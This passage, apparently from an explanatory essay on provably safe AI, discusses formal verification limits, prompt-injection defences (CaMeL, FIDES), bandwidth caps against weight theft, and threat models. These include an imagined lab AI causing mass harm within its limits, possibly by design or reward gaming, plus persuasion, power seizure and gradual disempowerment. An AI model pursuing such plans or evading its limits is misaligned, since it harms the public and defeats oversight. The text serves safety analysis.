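One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

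Dickson adds that the threats people worry about most are the hardest to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a disease may last for years. Even an adequate model would need detailed measurements of a real body as its starting point. Dickson also doubts that AI will supply such models before AI itself becomes dangerous. A buyer with a correct proof would still have to establish that the actual machine matches the one the proof describes, with no hidden circuits or manufacturing defects.

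Some of these objections don't apply to the more modest proposals. A synthesiser that refuses a fixed list of sequences, for example, doesn't require a simulated human body. Dickson's point about inspecting the machine still applies, since somebody could have wired around the check.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, raises a more general objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that dividing the problem into a world model, a specification and a verifier does not remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He likes formal verification, but as one method among several.

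In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, Omohundro (2024) invited people to say what puzzled them about such guarantees. Jobst Heitzig replied that he found it unclear what the guarantees ensure, since every model is wrong to some extent.

Omohundro has answered that the relevant physics is already known. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything that happens at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, except in extreme places such as black holes. Breaking a chemical bond takes less than 10 electronvolts, so ordinary machines operate at energies at least ten billion times lower than that limit.

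However, nobody can calculate how a pump behaves from the equations of particle physics, even though those equations are known. Engineers use separate approximations for friction and for fluids, and get many of the numbers from experiments. One critic doubts that someone who knew only the fundamental equations, and had never seen ice, could work out how water freezes under pressure. The known laws make new forces an unlikely reason for a lock to fail, but they don't rule out a worn spring.

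Omohundro's better reply is that a proof doesn't need to predict exactly what a machine will do. It only has to bound it. Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its resting point and moving at speed v. Its energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

stays constant. The first term is never negative, so ½kx² can never exceed E, and therefore

|x| ≤ √(2E/k).

If k is 200 newtons per metre and E is 1 joule, the mass never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting point. Proving this takes no simulation. The bound holds as long as nothing adds energy, but a person who pushes the mass can add enough to exceed it.

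Bounds can also become too loose to use. Suppose we know only that x lies between 0 and 1, and we want to bound x − x, which is always 0. A program that bounds each x separately allows one to be 0 while the other is 1, so it finds only that the result lies between −1 and 1. In a large neural network, such errors can grow from layer to layer until the bound is useless. Methods that track how quantities depend on one another can give tighter bounds, but they can take far more computing.

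Omohundro accepts that bounding a complex network directly may not be fruitful, and would instead have the AI write simple programs that come with their own proofs. His second main argument is that people can design systems to be verifiable. No method can verify every program, but engineers can choose to build only the kinds they know how to verify. One critic replied that requiring such programs would make an AI cripplingly uncompetitive. That objection is serious for a general-purpose assistant but much weaker for a valve controller, which has only a few things to do.

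Omohundro also concedes that an adversary could tamper with the manufacture of a steel beam so that it fails in a way engineers' models leave out, even though those models describe bending well. He concludes that the formal models must cover vulnerabilities in their own assumptions. This helps the critics' case, because someone has to think of those vulnerabilities first, as they had to for seL4's registers.

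How much this matters depends on the property. Suppose the laboratory's robotic arm has two rigid sections, each 0.9 metres long, and a base fixed at the bench's centre. The tip can never be more than 1.8 metres from the centre, whatever software runs the arm. The proof takes one line of geometry and relies on the sections not stretching and the bolts holding, both of which an inspector can check. If the arm picks up a rod that sticks out half a metre, it can reach 2.3 metres, so the operators also have to control what it can hold.

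Effects on systems that belong to other people are much harder to bound. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's database. Proving that it never will would require an accurate model of every database the program might contact. This is already very hard in software, where people can in principle copy the other system exactly, and it is harder in biology.

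### A bet on an unpickable lock

In their 2024 post on provably safe AI, Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested designing a mechanical lock and proving that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would try, or that the attempt would fail in design or manufacture, or that the lock would be picked. Omohundro said he was not into betting. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

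The terms are as follows:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the verification doesn't show that nobody can pick it mechanically, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three consistent copies.
- If such a lock exists, experts get their chance to pick it. Hatfield-Dodds wins if one of them succeeds.
- Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts and failed.
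- If there are no credible attempts, or nobody can tell whether anyone made the locks, each gives half his stake to charity.

The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys, and lock-pickers may study it in advance. An agreed arbiter will settle disputes. At these odds, Goldhaber comes out ahead on average if his chance of winning is above about 9 per cent. The bet is still open because the first deadline has not passed.

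A lock is a good test case because it has few parts and a single purpose. Even so, the parties soon began discussing what "picking" means. Somebody might build a device that opens the lock without damage, using a method no locksmith has tried. A proof that covers only known techniques would not rule out this method, while a proof about every possible movement of every part would need a model of how the metal wears and bends.

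If nobody builds a lock by the deadline, Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet, but the result will be uninformative if nobody with the right skills tried. It would be more impressive if experts tried to pick the locks and failed. That would still be an experiment on three or more locks, and it would support the proof's assumptions in the same way that any test supports a design.

### How quickly a guarantee decays

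Dalrymple and colleagues' discount for a doubtful model, (1 − ε)ⁿ, becomes severe over long runs. If ε, the chance that the model is wrong at any one step, is one in a million, the bound after a million steps is

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

If a safety guarantee has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, the chance that it holds for a million steps is only about 37 per cent. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours.

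To keep the figure at 99 per cent for a year, the same controller needs an ε of about one in 31 billion. Testing could hardly establish that, because showing it with 95 per cent confidence would take about 94 billion steps without an error, or roughly 300 years at ten steps a second. Engineers could run many copies at once, but the tests would still cover only the conditions they had thought to include.

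The formula suits errors that can newly occur at each step, such as a gust of wind stronger than the model allows. Many modelling errors are present from the start. The register fault that the seL4 Foundation repaired in 2026 had been in every earlier version for 32-bit Arm processors, so the model was wrong from the first step. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of containing a permanent flaw, and there is no other source of error, the guarantee stays at 99 per cent however long the machine runs.

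The chance that somebody finds the flaw changes over time. Unlike wind disturbing a controller, a capable AI might search for the one step at which the model fails. A low error rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of how long that search would take.

### Labels on an agent's data

The approach behind seL4 also works inside a single AI agent. A language-model agent that reads an email may treat text in it as an instruction, which lets the sender take control through what is called prompt injection. Training makes models more resistant to this but offers no guarantee, so some researchers use information-flow control, in which ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and where it may go.

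CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second extracts values from untrusted material, such as emails, but cannot use tools. A separate interpreter runs the program and attaches a label to every value.

The label records a value's sources and the people who may read it. If the program combines x and y to make z, then

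sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Suppose the enzyme laboratory's operators and its safety officer are allowed to read a test report, while the operators and a supplier are allowed to read a price quotation. Only the operators may read a summary that draws on both. If the program tries to email the summary to the supplier, the interpreter compares the address with the summary's label and stops the message, without needing to judge its content.

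The guarantee is that text in an email cannot add steps to the program or send data to anyone the policy excludes. The text can still make a permitted step go wrong, as when a supplier quotes a false price and the agent orders at that price. Information can also escape indirectly, for instance through the number of times the program repeats an action, just as timing can reveal a secret in seL4.

CaMeL causes a modest loss of usefulness. The researchers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with attacks hidden in the data. In the first version of their paper, CaMeL completed 67 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantee in force. In a revised version, the figure was 77 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for an agent with no defence.

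Microsoft researchers published a related system called FIDES the same year. It labels data by how confidential it is and whether its source is trustworthy. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES can store the text under a name and give the planning model only the name. If the planning model has to read the text, everything it produces afterwards gets the lower level of trust, and FIDES can refuse actions that require a higher one.

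Both designs mainly protect an honest user from a dishonest outsider. They help less if the planning model has bad aims, since it could write a harmful program that breaks no rule about data. The interpreter would still enforce the policy on that program, but how much protection this gives depends on who wrote the policy and what they thought to forbid. The labels are close to concept-light, but somebody has to decide who may read what.

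### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing bits can also protect the AI itself from theft. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, take up a lot of space, and a thief needs most or all of them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic's report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, describes early controls on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. Security systems can block traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until a thief who had broken in would find it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed.

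Suppose a model has 500 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 8 trillion bits in all. At one megabit per second, copying them takes

8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds,

or about 93 days. The defenders have three months to notice a line that is running at full capacity day and night. A cautious thief who used only 1 per cent of the line would need about 25 years.

The calculation depends on the size of the file but not on the thief's intentions or skill. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes a model somewhat less accurate and cuts the time to 23 days. Two unmonitored lines would halve the time. Somebody who carries a disk out of the building avoids the limit, so the company also has to control the doors.

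A tight bandwidth limit is harder to keep when the model serves customers. If a model writes 50 tokens a second for each user, and each token takes about 32 bits, one user needs 1,600 bits a second. A one-megabit line can serve about 600 people at once. A service with a million simultaneous users needs 1.6 gigabits per second, and at that rate a thief could send out the weights in about 83 minutes. A company can reduce this risk by letting only text pass from the computers that hold the weights to those that face the public, or by giving each user a separate small allowance. The company would have to enforce that allowance for every account, and a thief may control many accounts.

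Limiting bandwidth protects data only if it is large enough to take a long time to send. At one megabit per second, an eight-character password can be sent in about a twentieth of a millisecond, and a page describing a better way to train models in about a fortieth of a second.

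## Which catastrophes can happen with every limit obeyed?

The enzyme laboratory can contribute to a catastrophe even if all six of its limits hold, every meter is accurate, and there are no covert channels. This is because the limits don't apply to the people who act on the laboratory's reports, and those people have their own electricity, money and authority.

### A disaster within the limits

In this imaginary case, the operators ask the AI for an enzyme that keeps bread soft longer. It sends them a design 300 amino acids long and a 150-word recommendation. The bench makes a 2-gram sample, which leaves through the hatch.

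A food company feeds the enzyme to rats for 90 days and finds nothing wrong. The regulator approves it, and the company borrows £50 million to build a factory. Within four years, 200 million people are eating bread made with the enzyme. If each person eats 60 kilograms of flour a year, and bakers add 40 grams of enzyme to each tonne, the factory has to make 480 tonnes a year, which is 240 million times the weight of the sample.

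The enzyme also turns a harmless substance in flour into a compound that slowly scars the kidneys. The damage takes eight years to show. By then, 1 per cent of the people who eat the bread, or 2 million people, have kidney failure. Most of them die because hospitals have too few dialysis machines.

The laboratory obeyed every limit:

- Energy: the site never drew more than 10 megawatts. The factory and the bakeries paid for their own power.
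- Matter: 2 grams left through the hatch, out of the 10 allowed that week.
- Distance: the robotic bench stayed within 2 metres of its centre.
- Computing: the processors stayed below 10²³ operations a day.
- Reversibility: the operators could always return the bench room to its morning state within an hour.
- Bits: the design took 1,300 bits and the recommendation about 7,200, out of the 10,000 allowed that day.

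All six limits hold under each of three explanations for the deaths. The AI may have made an honest mistake, or the deaths may have been its goal. It may also have been rewarded only for soft bread and a clean 90-day test, so its score did not depend on what happened in the eighth year.

The disaster also required other safeguards to fail, including the company's tests and the regulator's review. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step from a first failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence. It counts three outcomes as existential: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The bread disaster is none of these, because doctors would eventually trace the illness, bakers would stop using the enzyme, and billions of people would never have eaten it.

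The company needed little persuasion, because it wanted the design and everything in the recommendation could have been true. Any design that other people build can have this kind of gain. The operators also can't recall a design, since anyone with a copy can keep using it.

### Persuading the people who read the output

An AI that can send only text can also act by changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

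In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

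| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Extra points when an AI did the persuading |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

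In the fourth experiment, each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' averaged 54. When limited to human length and typing speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the shift in opinion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

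This is some evidence that a limit on bits would help. The laboratory allows about 200 words a day, fewer than in one of the AI's normal replies. But the slowed AI shifted opinion by nearly 10 points using about 350 words per conversation. The text line could carry that many words in two days, although nobody has tested whether a conversation spread over two days would shift opinion as much.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The participants were volunteers who could give away at most £1. The researchers told the AI what to argue for, so the results don't show what an AI with its own aims would do. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

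We can also learn little about rare, drastic reactions from an average shift in opinion. Even if the researchers had looked for such reactions and found none among 6,923 people, they could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one person in 2,300 reacts that way. An operator at the laboratory may read the AI's messages every day for years, and we don't know the effect of repeated conversations. If the operator had already opened the sluice gate, it would not matter that the shift in opinion later faded. The experiments do not show whether an AI could replace somebody's goals altogether, as in Wei Dai's fortress example.

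### Helping a small group seize power

An AI could help a group seize power while obeying every limit. The group would have its own money and weapons, and might already hold office, so all it would need from the AI is advice. The AI would use no more electricity to plan a coup than to plan a harvest, and it could send a few pages of advice through the text line in a week or two.

Rulers have so far needed many people's cooperation, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and they can refuse orders or support an uprising. If AI systems did this work, a small group could rule with far fewer willing helpers.

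Limits on bits would make that harder. A government that wanted an AI to send one 10-bit decision a day about each of a million citizens would need 10 million bits, a thousand times the laboratory's allowance. Within the limit, an AI could still advise the plotters, but they would need a thousand such systems to do the daily work of a police force.

The companies that build AI could also gain power without exceeding any physical limit. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every political campaign had the same persuasive AI, its maker could decide which positions it would argue for.

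### Many systems that each obey the rules

A limit on one system doesn't limit how many systems there are. Ten thousand laboratories like this one could together draw 100 gigawatts, send out 100 kilograms of material a week and transmit 100 million bits a day. A government could also cap the national totals, and the rule would still be purely physical.

Caps on the totals don't stop systems from failing together. Suppose a thousand water companies each use an AI system that has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten systems fail on a typical day, and the chance that 50 fail on the same day is less than one in a billion billion. But if they all run the same model with the same fault, all thousand fail together on one day in a hundred.

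*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of the language-model services that businesses connected to their own software, and warns that a failure in these services could affect many companies at once. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a slower process, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Each disruption could come from a system that obeys all its limits.

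### Losing control through dependence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society gradually, without any AI seizing it. Today companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, pay for work has made up around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. This dependence gives institutions a reason to serve people, in addition to the pressure from votes and boycotts.

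If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken. People would earn less and so have less influence as customers. A government that taxed AI companies would depend less on its citizens, as governments that live on oil revenue already do. The government could share out the money, but citizens would then depend on it more than it depended on them. Companies that kept people in charge might lose business to companies that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues say that this can happen while every AI system meets its specification.

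The enzyme laboratory could play a small part in such a drift. If its designs are reliably better than human ones, companies will stop hiring enzyme chemists and students will stop training for the job. After 20 years there may be nobody left who can check a design. Rebuilding the profession could take a generation, even though the operators can still restore the bench room within an hour.

The argument is weakest in claiming that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegating work to AI doesn't establish this, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can change course. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one, says that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for some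 essential work, those people would keep some bargaining power.

### Silence and bad advice

Five of the six limits are maximums, and the other, reversibility, forbids lasting change, so an AI that never does anything obeys them all. Suppose the operators come to rely on the AI to warn them about contaminated samples. If it one day sends no warning, a contaminated sample goes out even though the AI has obeyed every limit.

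The operators could require at least one message a day, which a counter can check. But the AI could satisfy that rule by writing "No problems today". Requiring it to report every important danger would help, but somebody would have to define an important danger.

Bad advice is just as hard to exclude by measurement, because "Use freezer 2" and "Use freezer 3" are the same length even if one freezer is broken. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Checking it requires a very detailed world model, since whether advice is harmful can depend on many kinds of facts. A different rule could forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read an AI's beliefs. That rule would also permit honest mistakes, such as one version of the bread disaster.

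### Why adding limits may not help

Adding limits would be very effective if the limits failed independently. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation for two redundant components. If each fails at a rate of at most 1/n and their failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². By the same reasoning, six independent limits that each missed a tenth of all catastrophes would together miss only one in a million.

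But the gaps in these limits are not independent. The bread enzyme case violated none of the six limits because other people did the work. If a tenth of catastrophes happen this way, the six limits together still fail to prevent that tenth.

We can write this with sets. Let S₁ to S₆ be the sets of plans that obey each limit. The AI may carry out any plan in

S = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S₆.

A plan that satisfies each limit separately is in all six sets, so it is also in S. A seventh limit can only remove plans from S, and it prevents a particular catastrophe only if it removes the plan that leads to that catastrophe. A cap on the laboratory's water use, for example, would have made no difference to the bread.

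Combining limits helps when one covers a gap in another. For example, a company can protect an AI's weights with both a bandwidth limit and searches at the door.

Rare gaps in the limits also matter more when an AI is capable. Suppose one permitted plan in a billion leads to a catastrophe. An AI that picks a permitted plan at random will almost certainly avoid catastrophe. But if the laboratory's AI needs 10¹² operations to evaluate a plan, its computing cap lets it evaluate 100 billion plans a day, about 100 of which would lead to a catastrophe.

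Finding such a plan is harmless unless the AI prefers it, and most goals give it no reason to prefer a catastrophe. The danger comes when something that causes harm also raises the AI's score. In the bread case, the compound that scars the kidneys might also keep the bread soft. An AI searching for the softest bread would then pick the harmful enzymes far more often than it would by chance. Gaining resources and avoiding interruption can also help with many goals, although Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this depends on the system and its constraints.

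Limits can even push an AI towards plans they don't cover. Suppose the AI's best plan needs 20 megawatts, and its second-best plan is to persuade a company to do the work. A 10-megawatt cap rules out the first plan, so the AI chooses the second, which no meter measures.

### Treating people as able to do anything

The main reply is that a verifier doesn't have to predict what people will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person with a set of possible behaviours, without saying how likely each one is. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set:

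for every reaction h in H, the outcome of message m and reaction h is safe.

This works well when people's bodies are all that matters. Suppose a person can move at up to 3 metres per second in any direction, and a robot can stop within half a second, during which the person can cover 1.5 metres. If the robot starts to brake whenever anyone comes within 1.5 metres plus its own stopping distance, it will be standing still before anyone can touch it, and we can prove this without modelling anyone's psychology.

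Readers are much harder to cover. If H contains everything a person could physically do, an operator who reads "Tuesday's test went well" could open the sluice gate and flood the valley, so the verifier must reject the message. It must also reject sending no message, because the operator could still open the gate.

Comparing each message with silence doesn't solve the problem. Some possible operator opens the gate after reading "Tuesday's test went well" but goes home if no message arrives. Every other message has a possible operator who reacts to it the same way, so only silence passes. The verifier could instead compare the worst outcome after a message with the worst outcome after silence. But some possible operator causes a flood in either case, so the difference is zero and every message passes, including one written to cause the flood. If the model assumes people can do anything, the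 rule therefore either forbids every message or allows them all.

A useful rule needs a smaller set of reactions H. Some restrictions on H can be physical. For example, if the sluice gate is locked and the operators have no key, H no longer includes opening it. Other restrictions rest on assumptions about people, such as that the operators will only test, store or discard a design. Someone has to justify such an assumption, and a capable AI may find a message that makes it false.

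Even a good model of the operators might not have prevented the bread disaster, because everyone involved behaved normally. The verifier would have needed a model of what the enzyme does to kidneys. It could instead assume that the human body might react in any way, but then it would have to reject every new enzyme.

*AI and World Models* (Worden, draft, January 2026) argues that a world model must include the social world. Worden compares a good safety argument with the one for a steam locomotive, which runs on rails, so engineers don't have to consider what it would do in a field or on a beach. But an AI's outputs affect people in many unforeseen ways, so a guardrail, a system that can block those outputs, will miss some of the harm if it predicts only physical consequences.

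Worden doubts that anyone can build an accurate social model soon. Unlike theories in physics, theories of history, psychology and economics usually don't have fairly precise limits or explain a lot of data with few assumptions, and many imply that human behaviour is unpredictable. People also tend to attribute thoughts and feelings to anything that can hold a conversation, so the guardrail would have to predict what users believe about the AI, often with little evidence about any particular user.

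The paper proposes using a wide range of probabilities and accepting a more cautious guardrail. Suppose the guardrail allows advice only if the chance of a disaster is below one in 10,000. Under a theory that is almost certainly right, the chance is one in a million, but there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival theory is right, and under that theory the chance is one in 100. The overall chance is about one in 5,000, so the guardrail blocks the advice.

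Both approaches therefore block a lot of harmless advice. Worden's approach has the advantage that evidence can relax the guardrail. If experiments ruled out the rival theory, the guardrail would allow the same advice. Experiments like those of Hackenburg and colleagues could provide evidence about ordinary persuasion, but they are far too small to measure one-in-a-million reactions.

Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful about accurate models. They argue that an AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would be impossible if nobody could model the world accurately. This argument is a reasonable reply to fears of a deliberate takeover, but it is weaker for the bread disaster, shared faults and gradual dependence, which can happen without anyone predicting them.

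### Which limits affect which risks

The table shows how the laboratory's own limits, if perfectly enforced, would affect risks inside and outside the laboratory. "Reduced" means a limit makes the outcome smaller, slower or harder to bring about.

| Risk | Energy, matter and distance | Computing | Reversibility of the bench room | 10,000 bits a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robotic bench hits someone 5 metres away | Excluded: no part of it can reach that far | Untouched: a blow takes almost no computing | Untouched: tidying the room doesn't heal an injury | Untouched: the bench's commands never leave the site |
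| Self-building machinery fills the bench room | Reduced: the energy cap makes growth linear | Untouched: simple machines need little computing | Excluded: the operators could not clear the room within an hour | Untouched: building inside requires no outgoing message |
| The AI's weights leave over the text line | Untouched: sending text takes very little energy | Untouched: copying takes little computing | Untouched: copying leaves the room as it was | Excluded in practice: a trillion bits would take 274,000 years |
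| The AI persuades an operator to do something disastrous | Untouched: the operator supplies the energy | Reduced: fewer drafts, though still over 100 million a day | Untouched: the change is in the operator's mind | Reduced: about 200 words a day |
| Other people build a harmful design | Untouched: they have their own factories | Reduced: the AI can search fewer designs | Untouched: the harm happens outside the room | Reduced: long designs take more days to send |
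| A small group seizes power with the AI's advice | Untouched: the group has its own money and weapons | Untouched: planning needs far less than the cap allows | Untouched: nothing in the room has to change | Reduced: advice fits, but daily orders about a million people don't |
| The effects of many compliant systems add up | Reduced: each adds less, but their number is unlimited | Reduced: each can do less, but they can share a fault | Untouched: the effects build up outside the room | Reduced: each sends less, but the total can still grow |
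| People lose control through dependence | Untouched: people can come to depend on text alone | Reduced: a weaker system replaces fewer people | Untouched: restoring a room doesn't restore lost skills | Reduced: 200 words a day can replace only some work |
| The AI stays silent or gives bad advice | Untouched: silence takes no energy | Untouched: less computing may even make advice worse | Untouched: the room can stay exactly as it was | Untouched: silence is free, and bad advice can be as short as good advice |

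## Where do human concepts return in the specification?

The enzyme laboratory's limits are stated only in terms of watts, grams, metres, operations, bits and the state of a room. But people chose the 10 megawatts, the 10 grams and the line of the outer wall. Critics of concept-light properties can therefore claim that human judgement has only moved from the formula into its parameters, the numbers and definitions that somebody must fill in before using it.

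Human judgement can return when people choose the system boundary, the variables to measure, the threshold, the comparison case and the exceptions. Cars and factory robots are good tests of this claim, because engineers and regulators have had to make these choices for real machines.

### Whose action was it?

A self-driving car being tested often carries a safety driver. Suppose the car goes a month without a crash, but only because the driver grabbed the wheel twice. The same sensor records show no system failures if the system boundary includes the driver, but two if it includes only the car.

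Engineers call these interventions disengagements, and developers often present a low count as evidence of safety. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, object that a car tested on easy roads can have no disengagements and still be unsafe in heavy traffic.

The enzyme laboratory has the opposite problem, because an operator may carry out the AI's plan instead of correcting it. If she opens the sluice gate on the AI's advice, somebody has to decide whether her act counts as the AI's output. We can trace the physical path from the text line to her eyes and from her hand to the gate. But the path would be similar if she had opened the gate after reading a weather report, and few people would call that the forecaster's act.

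### Force or pressure?

Safety standards for robots that work beside people limit both force and pressure. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, explain how the two fit together. If A is the area of contact, p the pressure limit and F the force limit, then

highest permitted force = pA for small areas, and F for large ones.

*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) proposes a pressure limit of 50 newtons per square centimetre and a force limit of 60 newtons for a robot that traps somebody's temple. If the force is spread evenly, 55 newtons over 1 square centimetre breaks only the pressure limit, while 80 newtons over 4 square centimetres breaks only the force limit. A meter that measured only pressure or only force would therefore miss one of these contacts.

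The specification uses both variables because of how the human body processes pain. Pain signals from many nerve endings meet in the spinal cord, which passes them on once their sum is large enough. A few strong signals from a narrow edge or many weak signals from a broad surface can reach that level. Engineers can measure both variables without knowing this, but whoever chose them had to know what hurts people.

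### How studies of pain became limits for robots

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 does not allow unintended contact with a robot to go beyond the onset of pain, a threshold researchers had to find by causing people slight pain.

DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* describes a study funded by Germany's statutory accident insurers. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy people, steadily increasing the force until it hurt. At the chewing muscle, the median person felt pain at 15 newtons, the most sensitive tenth at 9 or less, and the least sensitive tenth at 26 or more. DGUV warns that the results don't readily apply to sick people, and leaves the standards committee to decide how to use them.

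These measurements supplied the limits for clamping by fairly sharp edges. Most of the other limits in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional estimates from earlier literature, so Behrens and colleagues tested 112 more people. In the clamping tests, each person held a switch that released the probe. In the impact tests, a pendulum struck them a little faster each time until they said it hurt. They wore sleep masks and headphones so they wouldn't tense their muscles beforehand.

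The researchers then fitted a curve to the results for each part of the body. For a blunt object pressing on the temple, the curve gives

force in newtons = exp(3.50 + 0.56 × ln(q/(1 − q))),

where q is the proportion of people who feel slight pain at or below that force. The researchers chose q = 0.75, which gives 61 newtons, because the existing clamping limits used the same percentile. At that force, three people in four already feel slight pain. Choosing q = 0.25 would have lowered the limit to 18 newtons, and q = 0.1 would have lowered it to 10. The experiment supplies the curve, but people have to choose the point on it.

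Several other choices also affect the final numbers:

- Men had higher pain thresholds at many places on the body, so the limits depend on who works beside the robot. The researchers assumed a workforce that is 70 per cent male.
- Physicians judged tests on the neck muscle too dangerous. Its proposed limits are those for the temple multiplied by about 1.2, a ratio taken from the earlier study.
- The pendulum tests used two different weights, but the proposal ignores the difference because separate limits would have complicated the standard.

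A later trial with 37 people, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, found that results vary considerably between studies because researchers set up the contact differently. The limits still have a safety margin, since the forces that cause slight pain in the arms and legs are well below those that injure. An error of a few newtons is therefore more likely to leave a worker sore than to break a bone.

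### A duty of care written as a distance

In law, a duty of care requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, turned one interpretation of this duty into a mathematical model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

RSS does not require a car never to be in an accident, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from driving into it. It requires the car never to cause one, and to allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. For a car following another along a lane, the smallest safe gap is

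d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B,

or zero if that comes out negative. The first three terms are the distance that the rear car needs to stop. It travels at speed v, may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The last term is the distance that the front car covers if it brakes from speed w at the hardest rate assumed, B.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 and b = 4 metres per second squared. The table shows how the choice of B affects the gap and the number of 5-metre cars that one lane can carry.

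| Hardest braking assumed for the front car (m/s²) | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 metres | 1,940 |
| 8 | 40 metres | 1,590 |
| 12 | 49 metres | 1,340 |
| No limit | 65 metres | 1,020 |

B is the clearest social choice in the formula because it depends on which risks a following driver may reasonably ignore. Engineers can measure their own car's response time and test its brakes, but B is an assumption about other drivers. The required braking rate b is also partly social, because it is how hard the car must brake, which may be less than how hard it can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set all four parameters, with different values for people and machines, and for wet or icy roads.

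*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), written for Mobileye's owner Intel, says the RSS parameters set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". A safe distance in Germany may not be the same as in Italy. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving fundamentally social, because it refers to what a particular society accepts.

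The critics' claim therefore needs two corrections. Some parameters, such as a computer's response time, are mostly facts about the machine, and some of the judgement stays in the formula itself. For example, if the front car rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind, by common sense the front car is to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to write a separate definition for cars moving towards each other, and no value of B could have replaced it.

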